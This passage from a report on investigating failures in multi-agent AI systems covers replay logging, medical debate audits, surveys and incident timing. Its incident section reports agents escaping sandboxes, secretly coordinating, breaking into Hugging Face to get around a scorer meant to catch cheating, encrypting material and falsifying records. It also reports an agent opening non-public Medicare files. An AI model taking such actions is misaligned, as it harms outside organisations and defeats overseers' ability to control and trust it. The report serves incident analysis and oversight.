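The log can't supply the old value because the pharmacist agent never made this request in the original run. It contains replies only to requests that agents made in that run, and a good repair often makes an agent send a new one. The hospital therefore needs either a copy of the patient's records from the time of the run or a database that can return the values it held at a given time.

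The provider may also have withdrawn the original version of the model. Replay needs no model for the steps before the developers' change, but every later step would then use a different one, and an improvement might come from the new model rather than from their change. The developers can check this by also replaying the old instructions with the new model.

### What a production system must keep for replay

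A log that people can read may not contain enough information to replay the run. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published logs from Who&When and MAST because the logs contained too little besides the agents' messages. They had to rerun the tasks, saving the system's state at every step.

Luan and colleagues' replay conditions and the hospital example together imply that a production system needs the following records in addition to an ordinary full trace.

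| Additional record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact requests and replies for every model and tool call, including errors and retries | The software can't match a request or return what the agent originally received |
| The order of events across parallel agents | An agent may receive the same messages in a different order and act differently |
| Versions of the agents' code, settings and supporting software | A software update may change the result and look like a repair |
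| Memory, files and queued messages at the start | Agents may begin with information from later runs |
| Clock readings, random values and human replies that affected the run | An agent may calculate a treatment schedule from today's date |
| The exact model version and generation settings | A newer model may get the credit for a repair |
| Dated copies of outside data | New lookups may return today's values |
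| Every action that changed an outside system, with an identifier for its result | A test may repeat a real order or search for one that doesn't exist in the test copy |

The model version can be hard to obtain. Luan and colleagues recorded the name "deepseek-v4-flash" but couldn't confirm the provider's exact revision. A hospital that needs reliable replays could require its supplier to report each revision and keep old ones available for an agreed period.

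Hydari and Iqbal also recommend recording how the software interpreted each model reply, whether the reply passed validation and whether a safety rule blocked an action. If a coordinator agent wrote a valid order but the software misread the dose, a record of the reply alone would not show the error.

Keeping these records takes engineering work as well as storage. Ma and colleagues found that adding saved states to two agent frameworks took considerable effort, and Huo and colleagues report that current testing frameworks offer little support for replay. The hospital should therefore replay some ordinary runs in its test copy before it needs to investigate a failure. If a replay stops at a request that doesn't match the records, the developers can look for the missing record or unrecorded change while they still have the original system for comparison.

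## Medical and financial systems, and what operators report

Most of the traces in the previous sections come from web searches, programming exercises and maths problems, where a wrong answer does little harm. Medical questions are closer to the hospital case, and several research groups have studied how teams of agents discuss them.

### An audit of medical discussions

Zhu, Gu and colleagues audited six medical multi-agent systems in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025). In most of them, agents play doctors who analyse a case, comment on one another's views and reach a joint answer. In MedAgents, for example, another agent writes up the doctors' opinions after each round, and the doctors review the text until they agree or reach the round limit.

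The researchers tested every system on six sets of multiple-choice medical questions, three with text and three with images, using four language models for each kind. They used 100 questions for each combination of system, question set and model, for a total of 14,400 cases. The multi-agent systems sometimes beat a single model answering alone, but many did worse where the single model was already strong.

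GPT-5.2 recorded what had gone wrong in 720 logs, and two clinical experts condensed its notes into ten failure modes. Two experts then independently labelled another 360 logs, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.76, and found no failures outside the ten. Gemini 3 Flash then checked for these failures at fixed points in each of the 14,400 discussions.

| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
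| Reading the case | Stating a finding that the case doesn't support | 16.63% |
| | Ignoring a required input, such as an image | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.42% |
| | Not using the role's specialist knowledge | 42.73% |
| | Choosing the wrong specialties for the case | 22.71% |
| | Leaving conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% |
| Decision | Trusting a role instead of checking the evidence | 28.76% |
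| | Contradicting an earlier round on the same findings | 18.53% |
| | Overlooking incompatible arguments | 5.48% |
| | Dropping a correct minority view | 5.11% |

The figure for wrong specialties covers only systems that choose their own specialists, and the figure for contradicting an earlier round covers only cases where the auditor could compare rounds.

Three medical experts checked 200 of the auditor's positive verdicts and 200 of its negative ones. A majority of them overruled 48 of the positive verdicts (24%) and six of the negative ones (3%). Correcting for these errors could raise some rates in the table and lower others. If the same error rates applied to dropped minority views, removing false alarms would lower the rate from 5.11% to 3.9%, but adding missed cases would raise it by 2.8 points, for a true rate of about 6.7%. The experts checked only 40 verdicts for each failure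 mode, so the true rate of any one of them is uncertain.

Repeated views were the most common failure. They appeared in nearly every discussion, so finding them in a trace gives an engineer almost no evidence about whether the answer was wrong.

The share of audits that found agents trusting a role rose from 35.30% at the first synthesis to 68.75% at the third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the synthesising agents increasingly accept earlier discussion without checking it. But systems such as MedAgents stop once the agents agree, so only disputed cases reach a third round, and those cases may simply be harder.

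### How a correct view gets lost

In one of the study's cases, a radiology agent correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a scan. Two other agents read them as normal, and the synthesis kept the majority's answer.

A benchmark would mark this answer wrong, but the score wouldn't show that one agent had the right answer and was outvoted. A developer who saw only the score might look for a model with better medical knowledge. A hospital has even less information, because it has no answer key and sees only a confident recommendation. It can't tell from the trace alone which minority views are correct, but it can log every dissenting view and show it to the doctor who makes the decision.

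Giving more weight to specialists doesn't solve the problem. In a case about a pelvic CT scan, two specialists kept to the same answer, but the synthesising agent chose another because the agent labelled "Radiology" preferred it. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure because the synthesising agent relied on the label without checking the image.

Checking whether early answers are correct can also miss errors elsewhere in an agent's output. In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image initially chose the correct option but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp. The other agents relied on that false description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer.

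### Correct answers from faulty work

Checking answers against a key can't reveal a faulty process that happens to produce the right answer. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine, the correct first treatment for a dangerously slow heartbeat. They explain how the drug works in three mutually exclusive ways, so at least two of the explanations are wrong.

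A flaw like this matters because it may change the answer for the next patient. Suppose the hospital's specialist agent drops the kidney result from one summary in five, regardless of the result. If 5% of patients have poor kidney function, 400 of the 2,000 daily runs contain the fault, but only 20 produce a wrong order. To have a 95% chance of finding the problem, a reviewer would have to check 299 finished orders, or compare only 14 of the specialist agent's summaries with their inputs.

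Errors in successful runs are common outside medicine too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labelled errors in 2,790 runs of research agents and found at least one in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones.

If 1% of runs failed and these rates still applied, an operator who raised an alarm for every error in a trace would find only about one failure in every 39 flagged runs. It makes more sense to review a sample of the errors and repair those that could hurt a different patient.

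### Whether agreement means anything

Wang and Yang tested whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. Three agents answered about 1,000 questions from two medical benchmarks, first alone and then after one round of debate. When agents chose the same answer, software checked for contradictions between their lines of reasoning and measured how similar the text was.

After the debate, contradictions fell from 10.4% to 3.5% of the compared steps on one benchmark and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. But the similarity scores also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on the first benchmark and to 0.769 on the second. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion", because the agents appear to agree more while their reasoning becomes less similar.

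The drop in contradictions may not be real. Wang and Yang left out the roughly 15% of questions for which no majority emerged after the debate. If every step in those discussions counted as a contradiction, debate would produce more contradictions than independent voting on both benchmarks. The drop in similarity is small and could partly reflect different wording. Three annotators' ratings of 50 pairs of explanations had a correlation of only 0.31 with the similarity score. The study gives good reason to doubt that agreement indicates shared reasoning, but weaker evidence that debate makes the reasoning diverge.

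Wang and Yang also tried a stricter format that required agents to support each claim with a named medical fact and state whether they agreed with particular claims by other agents. Similarity after debate rose to about 0.91, though some of the increase may come from the shared template. The outputs also became about 9% longer. The format could still help with diagnosis, because the trace would record which claim an agent rejected and why.

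Another way to test agreement is to challenge it. In an example from *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever and signs of pneumonia. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and none of the explanations accounted for the week in hospital. When the model received retrieved documents that challenged this answer, all eight changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct. On a question about antibodies, eight correct answers did not change after a similar challenge.

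The votes were unanimous in both cases, so only the challenge distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. However, these examples come from the two extremes of the method's results and don't show how often it works. The challenge also depends on finding documents that address the mistake.

Agreement is particularly weak evidence when all the agents use the same model, because they may share blind spots. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the same model for every agent within each run. They advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis that still needs checking.

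### From exam questions to a ward

A benchmark question presents a fixed set of facts and a list of possible answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out the pressures of a hospital ward, where test results arrive late, the patient's condition changes, and staff have to decide which questions to ask. They also acknowledge that systems connected to patient records or able to order tests may fail in additional ways.

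The hospital's agents rely on those connections, whereas most of the audited agents discuss one question together. The audit is useful for deciding what to look for in a medical trace, but we can't use its percentages to predict how many wrong orders a hospital system would file.

### Financial work

It's unclear whether anyone has audited discussions among financial agents in similar depth. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, does examine the traces of failed runs. A language model finds the agent's first clear mistake in each trace and describes it. People then help group the descriptions into categories, and a model assigns each mistake to one.

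This rule is easier to apply than finding the earliest decisive error, because it doesn't require working out whether correcting the step would have made the run succeed. But using it could mean blaming a harmless early mistake for a later failure. The traces described in the paper consist of tool calls, model responses and reasoning, so the method doesn't directly address problems between agents.

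*BankerToolBench* also warns that an agent may take a shortcut and present falsified data as if it followed logically. This would be hard to spot in a financial model, because a spreadsheet calculates the same way with an invented revenue figure as with a real one. A reader would have to trace the figure back to its source to notice.

Huo and colleagues describe a hypothetical loan-approval agent whose subagents make hundreds of calls to outside software to process one application with many documents. The example suggests how large a task diagnosing a failure could be, but because it is hypothetical, it offers no evidence about how often such a system fails or how long a bank would need to find the cause.

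### What teams with deployed agents report

Banks already use agents, though many deployed systems are simpler than that example. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Finance and banking was an application area for 44% of the systems whose owners reported application areas.

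Of the 60 systems with data on autonomy, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The interviewed teams were similarly cautious, and 16 of the 20 used workflows whose main stages people had fixed in advance. One system that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

The results on Who&When suggest that short runs are easier to diagnose, but a person's intervention doesn't necessarily end the run. If someone approves an incomplete summary at step 8 and the agents continue to step 40, an engineer may still have to search all 40 steps.

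Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about how they check output quality, 74% relied on domain experts, operators or users, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark for their system and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions in live use.

Some teams combined human and automated checks. They had a language model score its confidence in each output, then had experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest, because the model can give a wrong output a high score.

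When asked about their main challenge, 38% of respondents chose "core technical performance", which includes reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. In the interviews, teams described incomplete tests, more errors on complex tasks, and difficulty connecting agents to older systems. Feedback could also be slow. The team behind the insurance agent might learn of a mistake only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

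Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed used closed models from outside companies, which makes it harder to preserve the exact model version needed to replay a failure. One team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows. Seventeen teams had also written their own agent software, so they may have had to build much of the logging themselves.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own contacts, conferences and an online course, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. Companies with embarrassing failures may have been less willing to talk. Some questions drew few answers. With 31 respondents, a result of 74% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%, even if the sample was representative. The answers reflect what practitioners believed or chose to disclose. A respondent may report that experts check the outputs without knowing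 how many errors those experts miss.

The models have also changed. The teams that named their models used systems such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and newer models may have led some of them to allow longer runs. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The Deloitte survey that Wang and colleagues cite is more recent and asked about governance. They report that Deloitte considers audit trails that record complete sequences of agent actions essential. This is a consultancy's recommendation, and the survey figures don't show whether companies with mature governance diagnose failures faster.

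### Time to detection and time to mitigation

Companies that run AI services keep incident records, which can show how long problems last. *Time to detection* runs from the start of an incident until a person or monitoring system detects it. *Time to mitigation* usually runs from the start until the service works acceptably again. Mitigation can come before diagnosis because engineers can sometimes stop the damage without knowing its cause.

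*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services, and automated monitors detected the rest. The AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate on average (1.12 units compared with 0.65). The difference in hours isn't known because Microsoft allowed only normalised times to be published.

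The gap may be partly due to the AI services' immaturity, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Engineers also resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the monitor's alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide. A person's report of a strange answer usually gives engineers less information.

In a closer study of serious AI incidents, Chen, Yan and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% by changing code. They mitigated 15.2% by restoring an earlier version of the software or its settings. If a recent update had caused the wrong orders, a hospital could do the same, then look for the faulty instruction without harming more patients. But if the specialist agent had dropped kidney results since its first day, the hospital would have no safe version to restore.

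*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs language models. Monitors caught 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported a problem. In April, a quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation. In May, that threshold rose to about 49 hours, which Ranganathan and colleagues attribute to manual repairs. These times include detection and diagnosis, so they don't show how long engineers spent looking for the cause.

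The two studies also cannot show whether detection improved between 2024 and 2025, because the later one covers only serious incidents at one service, while the earlier one's detection figures cover incidents of all severities at many services.

Most of these incidents had obvious symptoms. Server errors with the general code 500 appeared in 74% of Ranganathan and colleagues' cases, and their breakdown implies that only about five of the 156 involved invalid outputs. A monitor that counts server errors would miss the hospital's overdose, because the request would appear to have succeeded.

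Mitigation time also depends heavily on what has to be repaired. *Diviner* (2026) analysed several thousand incidents in systems that recommend and rank content, and median mitigation times differed more than tenfold both between causes and within them. Engineers could end some incidents by undoing a change, but had to repair data or retrain a model to end others. A team that takes three days to mitigate a problem may have diagnosed it in an hour and spent the rest retraining a model.

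### Failures that set off no alarm

The hospital case is more like the incidents in *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which come from a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to one user. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system had failed while all the automated checks reported that it was healthy.

These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of them, even though the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. If the hospital system filed 20 wrong orders a day, a failure that went unnoticed for 13 hours would affect about 11 patients, and one that went unnoticed for 60 days would affect 1,200.

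In one incident, a language model received an error page from a web request in its input. The model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine report. Wu calls this *fail-plausible* behaviour, meaning that the system converts an internal error into believable false content. The error page would have been easy to recognise in the model's input, but nothing in the report indicated that an error had occurred.

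Logging alone wouldn't have solved the problem. In another incident, a component couldn't find a file and ran in a fallback mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see how much the system's rule-based checks had helped. The checks had prevented none of the original failures, but after each diagnosis Wu could add new ones, which then blocked 87% of the failures from recurring. This supports the earlier argument that diagnosis improves prevention, though Wu was assessing his own system.

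Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the 70% doesn't apply to failures in general, and failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reader checked the categories. The system served only one person, who presumably knew what its reports should look like. A nurse who sees a small part of a hospital system's output might take longer to notice a problem.

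Wu recommends that every incident report include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. For the hospital, the entries would be "two days" and "a nurse", from which its managers could see that none of their automated checks had caught the failure.

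## What investigations of real incidents could and could not establish

At least some of the details that Wu recommends appear in published accounts of a few incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against outsiders.

The largest incident was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards turned off to reveal their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment, but many agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

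### Two months of warnings

The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents' access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs begin leaving one another notes on a shared server |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team observes the notes and some forbidden internet access |
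| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover an administrator-level break-in on the server and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
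| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after the agents entered its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

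Two days was a long time in this attack, because the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The cost-of-delay formula used earlier assumes a fault does the same harm each day, so it would understate the value of stopping an attack like this in its first few hours.

OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion 12 days after they gained a new route to the internet on 8 July, and 55 days after the notes were first seen in May. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It's unclear how long OpenAI would have taken to make the connection without that alert.

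The problem was detected on 27 June, and the staff who responded correctly identified the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but they misjudged how serious this was. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the weakness that agents had used to take over the server. The agents still had the same reasons to look for another weakness, and they had found one by 8 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point or understand why communication between agents mattered. One part of the company had the information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it, much like the kidney result in the hospital case.

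OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response. But its list contains only warnings that turned out to matter. A company running tens of thousands of agents may also get many warnings that lead to nothing, and without a count of those, outsiders can't judge how obvious the important ones were.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Hugging Face began with only its own side of the record. While stopping the intrusion, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's description of what it did next. The staff:

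1. matched entries in the agents' logs with the commands the agents had run and the answers they had submitted to the evaluation;
2. used a language model to decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted;
3. matched these actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs;
4. grouped about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters.

An attacker doesn't pass a trace identifier to the system it attacks, so the staff had to match the two sets of records by their contents. The actions ran from 9 to 13 July, averaging one every 22 seconds. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person 293 hours. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the staff also had to separate the few that mattered from thousands that achieved nothing.

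Hugging Face first tried commercial language models for this analysis, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Other operators may want to choose and test such a model before they need it.

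The reconstruction could establish what the attacker did and which credentials it took, but much less about who the attacker was. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible. The later timeline that Schneier quotes refers to "the agent", although about 700 agents had taken part.

Attributing the attack also required OpenAI's records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

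Each company had held part of the evidence for days. The hospital could face a similar delay if its specialist and reviewer agents came from different suppliers and neither supplier could see the other's logs.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices, along with a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

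The researchers spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. From these, the researchers could estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 of them had joined the attack.

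To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers also had to reconstruct them. They tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 72,000 hours, or 36 working years, to read them all. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the usage, worth about $400,000, for free.

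Using this model to analyse the transcripts was risky because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues report that it missed a large amount of data when preparing one figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

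The researchers checked what they could by hand but say they still had to defer substantially to the model. They expect some errors remain and can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them. Their broad findings are probably more reliable than individual anecdotes, because the counts of messages and agents don't depend on a sympathetic reading of any one transcript.

### What caused the attack

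Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they carried out the attack to steal the benchmark's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face partly to get around this check, which Wijk and colleagues understand OpenAI wasn't using.

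The two explanations call for different repairs. If the agents were mainly seeking the solutions, OpenAI could stop using benchmarks whose solutions are stored online. If impossible tasks led them to look for ways to cheat, removing those tasks would probably help more. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

Written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to a model's motives, as Anthropic's experiments with hints showed. But here the agents also discussed the scoring in messages that other agents acted on, which makes the second explanation more convincing than private reasoning alone would.

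It is much harder to identify which agent and which step caused the failure. On 8 July, one agent opened the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task. If somebody had stopped it, the others would probably still have found each other, because other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier. In an incident of this size, conditions that all the agents shared, such as impossible tasks and a common server, explain the failure more usefully than any single step.

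Researchers could have tested this with a replay, giving the same model solvable tasks in a sealed copy of the environment to see whether it still tried to cheat. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and it told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out the most direct test of the diagnosis.

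The transcripts also left simpler questions open, such as why many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know. A deliberate response is unlikely, since OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until eight days later.

### Why a trace needs corroboration

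Agents had falsified parts of some of the records the investigators used. A trace therefore needs to be checked against a separate source, preferably one the agents couldn't alter. Technical protections for logs help, but an entry that matches someone else's record is stronger evidence than a well-protected entry alone.

Wijk and colleagues traced messages on the board back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. Hugging Face's platform logs provide a better check, because a different company kept them. Independent researchers have since reconstructed parts of the attack from public evidence alone, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes many behaviours that weren't publicly known before.

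The hospital could run a similar check with little effort. If the coordinator agent's log records that it filed a standard dose, the pharmacy's dispensing record should show the same dose. The eGFR in the specialist agent's recorded input should match the laboratory's copy.

### How independent the investigation was

The Indian Express criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms of METR's investigation, limiting it to the week of the attack and allowing the researchers on site for only a few days. The agreed scope excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed no more than 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning.

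Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

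The restrictions probably weakened the account of OpenAI's actions more than the account of the agents' actions. An operator trying to learn from the incident would want to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI's account of that day records the staff's advice but not the reason for it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish the reason because their scope excluded the company's handling of the incident and checking the claims in its report.

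METR had already proposed more thorough investigations in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

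Investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would then look for the origins of the behaviour in the models' training. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data for this second step. At OpenAI, METR's investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their investigation did not cover the role of training.

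Training may matter a great deal in this case. OpenAI reports that the main model was trained during the period when agents could use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet. The model might have learned then that looking for such routes helps. One OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators couldn't pursue either possibility, so their work explains why the agents cheated in these tests better than it explains why they were inclined to cheat at all.

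Painter (2026) stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Outsiders still depend on companies for many of those facts. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what the evaluators see. Anthropic's first evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

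### An 84-day delay and a one-hour response

SBS News (September 2026) and The Straits Times (October 2026) reported a case with a much longer delay. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

The two dates don't show how much of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed. If most of it did, better monitoring would have helped. If OpenAI knew early on, the problem was late reporting, for which the law may set deadlines. Either way, the portal's operator lost 84 days in which it could have checked its own records. If an operator deletes detailed access logs after 60 days, a warning on day 84 comes too late for it to use those logs to corroborate the incident.

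The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much faster to an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing agents' hacking abilities with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. AISI ended the tests and, according to Cyber Daily, launched an investigation within an hour of discovering the activity.

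However, the hour is counted from discovery. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone outside.

AISI had a simpler job than OpenAI or Hugging Face because it had run the agents itself, so it knew whose they were, and it had 122 runs to examine. It found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts don't show that Mythos 5 is more likely to misbehave unless both models had a similar number of runs.

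The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI identified five factors that may have contributed, including the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. Finding out which factors mattered would require rerunning the tests with one factor changed at a time.

### Delays and evidence compared

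These few selected cases can't show how long diagnosis usually takes. They became public partly because they were serious. Two of the three arose in tests, and the Medicare case involved a single agent. In all three, agents took forbidden actions on someone else's systems, which security monitoring is more likely to detect than a wrong dose in a correctly filed order.

| Investigation | Delays | Evidence |
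|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 2 days from entry into production to cutting off access, then 7 days to learn whose agents were responsible | Its own platform logs and some of the agents' logs, recovered from an outside machine |
| OpenAI | 11 days from the agents' new internet access to the alert, then 1 day to connect them to the intrusion | The agents' transcripts, files from its server and an outside account, and Hugging Face's confirmation |
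| METR and Redwood | Began 16 days after the attack ended and published 28 days later | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but no access to the main model |
| Medicare portal | 84 days from the agent's access to the government learning of it | Press reports of the two dates |
| AISI | Up to 3 days from the first activity to detection, then less than an hour to start investigating | Its own records of 122 runs and of data leaving its systems |

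## What the law requires to be logged, kept and reported

The companies in these investigations relied largely on records they had chosen to keep, but in some fields the law requires companies to keep records. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose main logging duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If the hospital bought its five agents from one company, that company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, but if the hospital built the system itself, it is both.

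### Which systems are high-risk, and from what date

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III to the Act lists the uses. According to SpringLex, which reproduces the text, they include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. Annex III also covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic. The products are those that need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, including many medical devices. Software that proposes drug doses for individual patients would probably be in this group.

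Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. If the hospital's triage agent sorts emergency patients, the duties could therefore cover all five agents.

The logging duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its recitals, the reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late.

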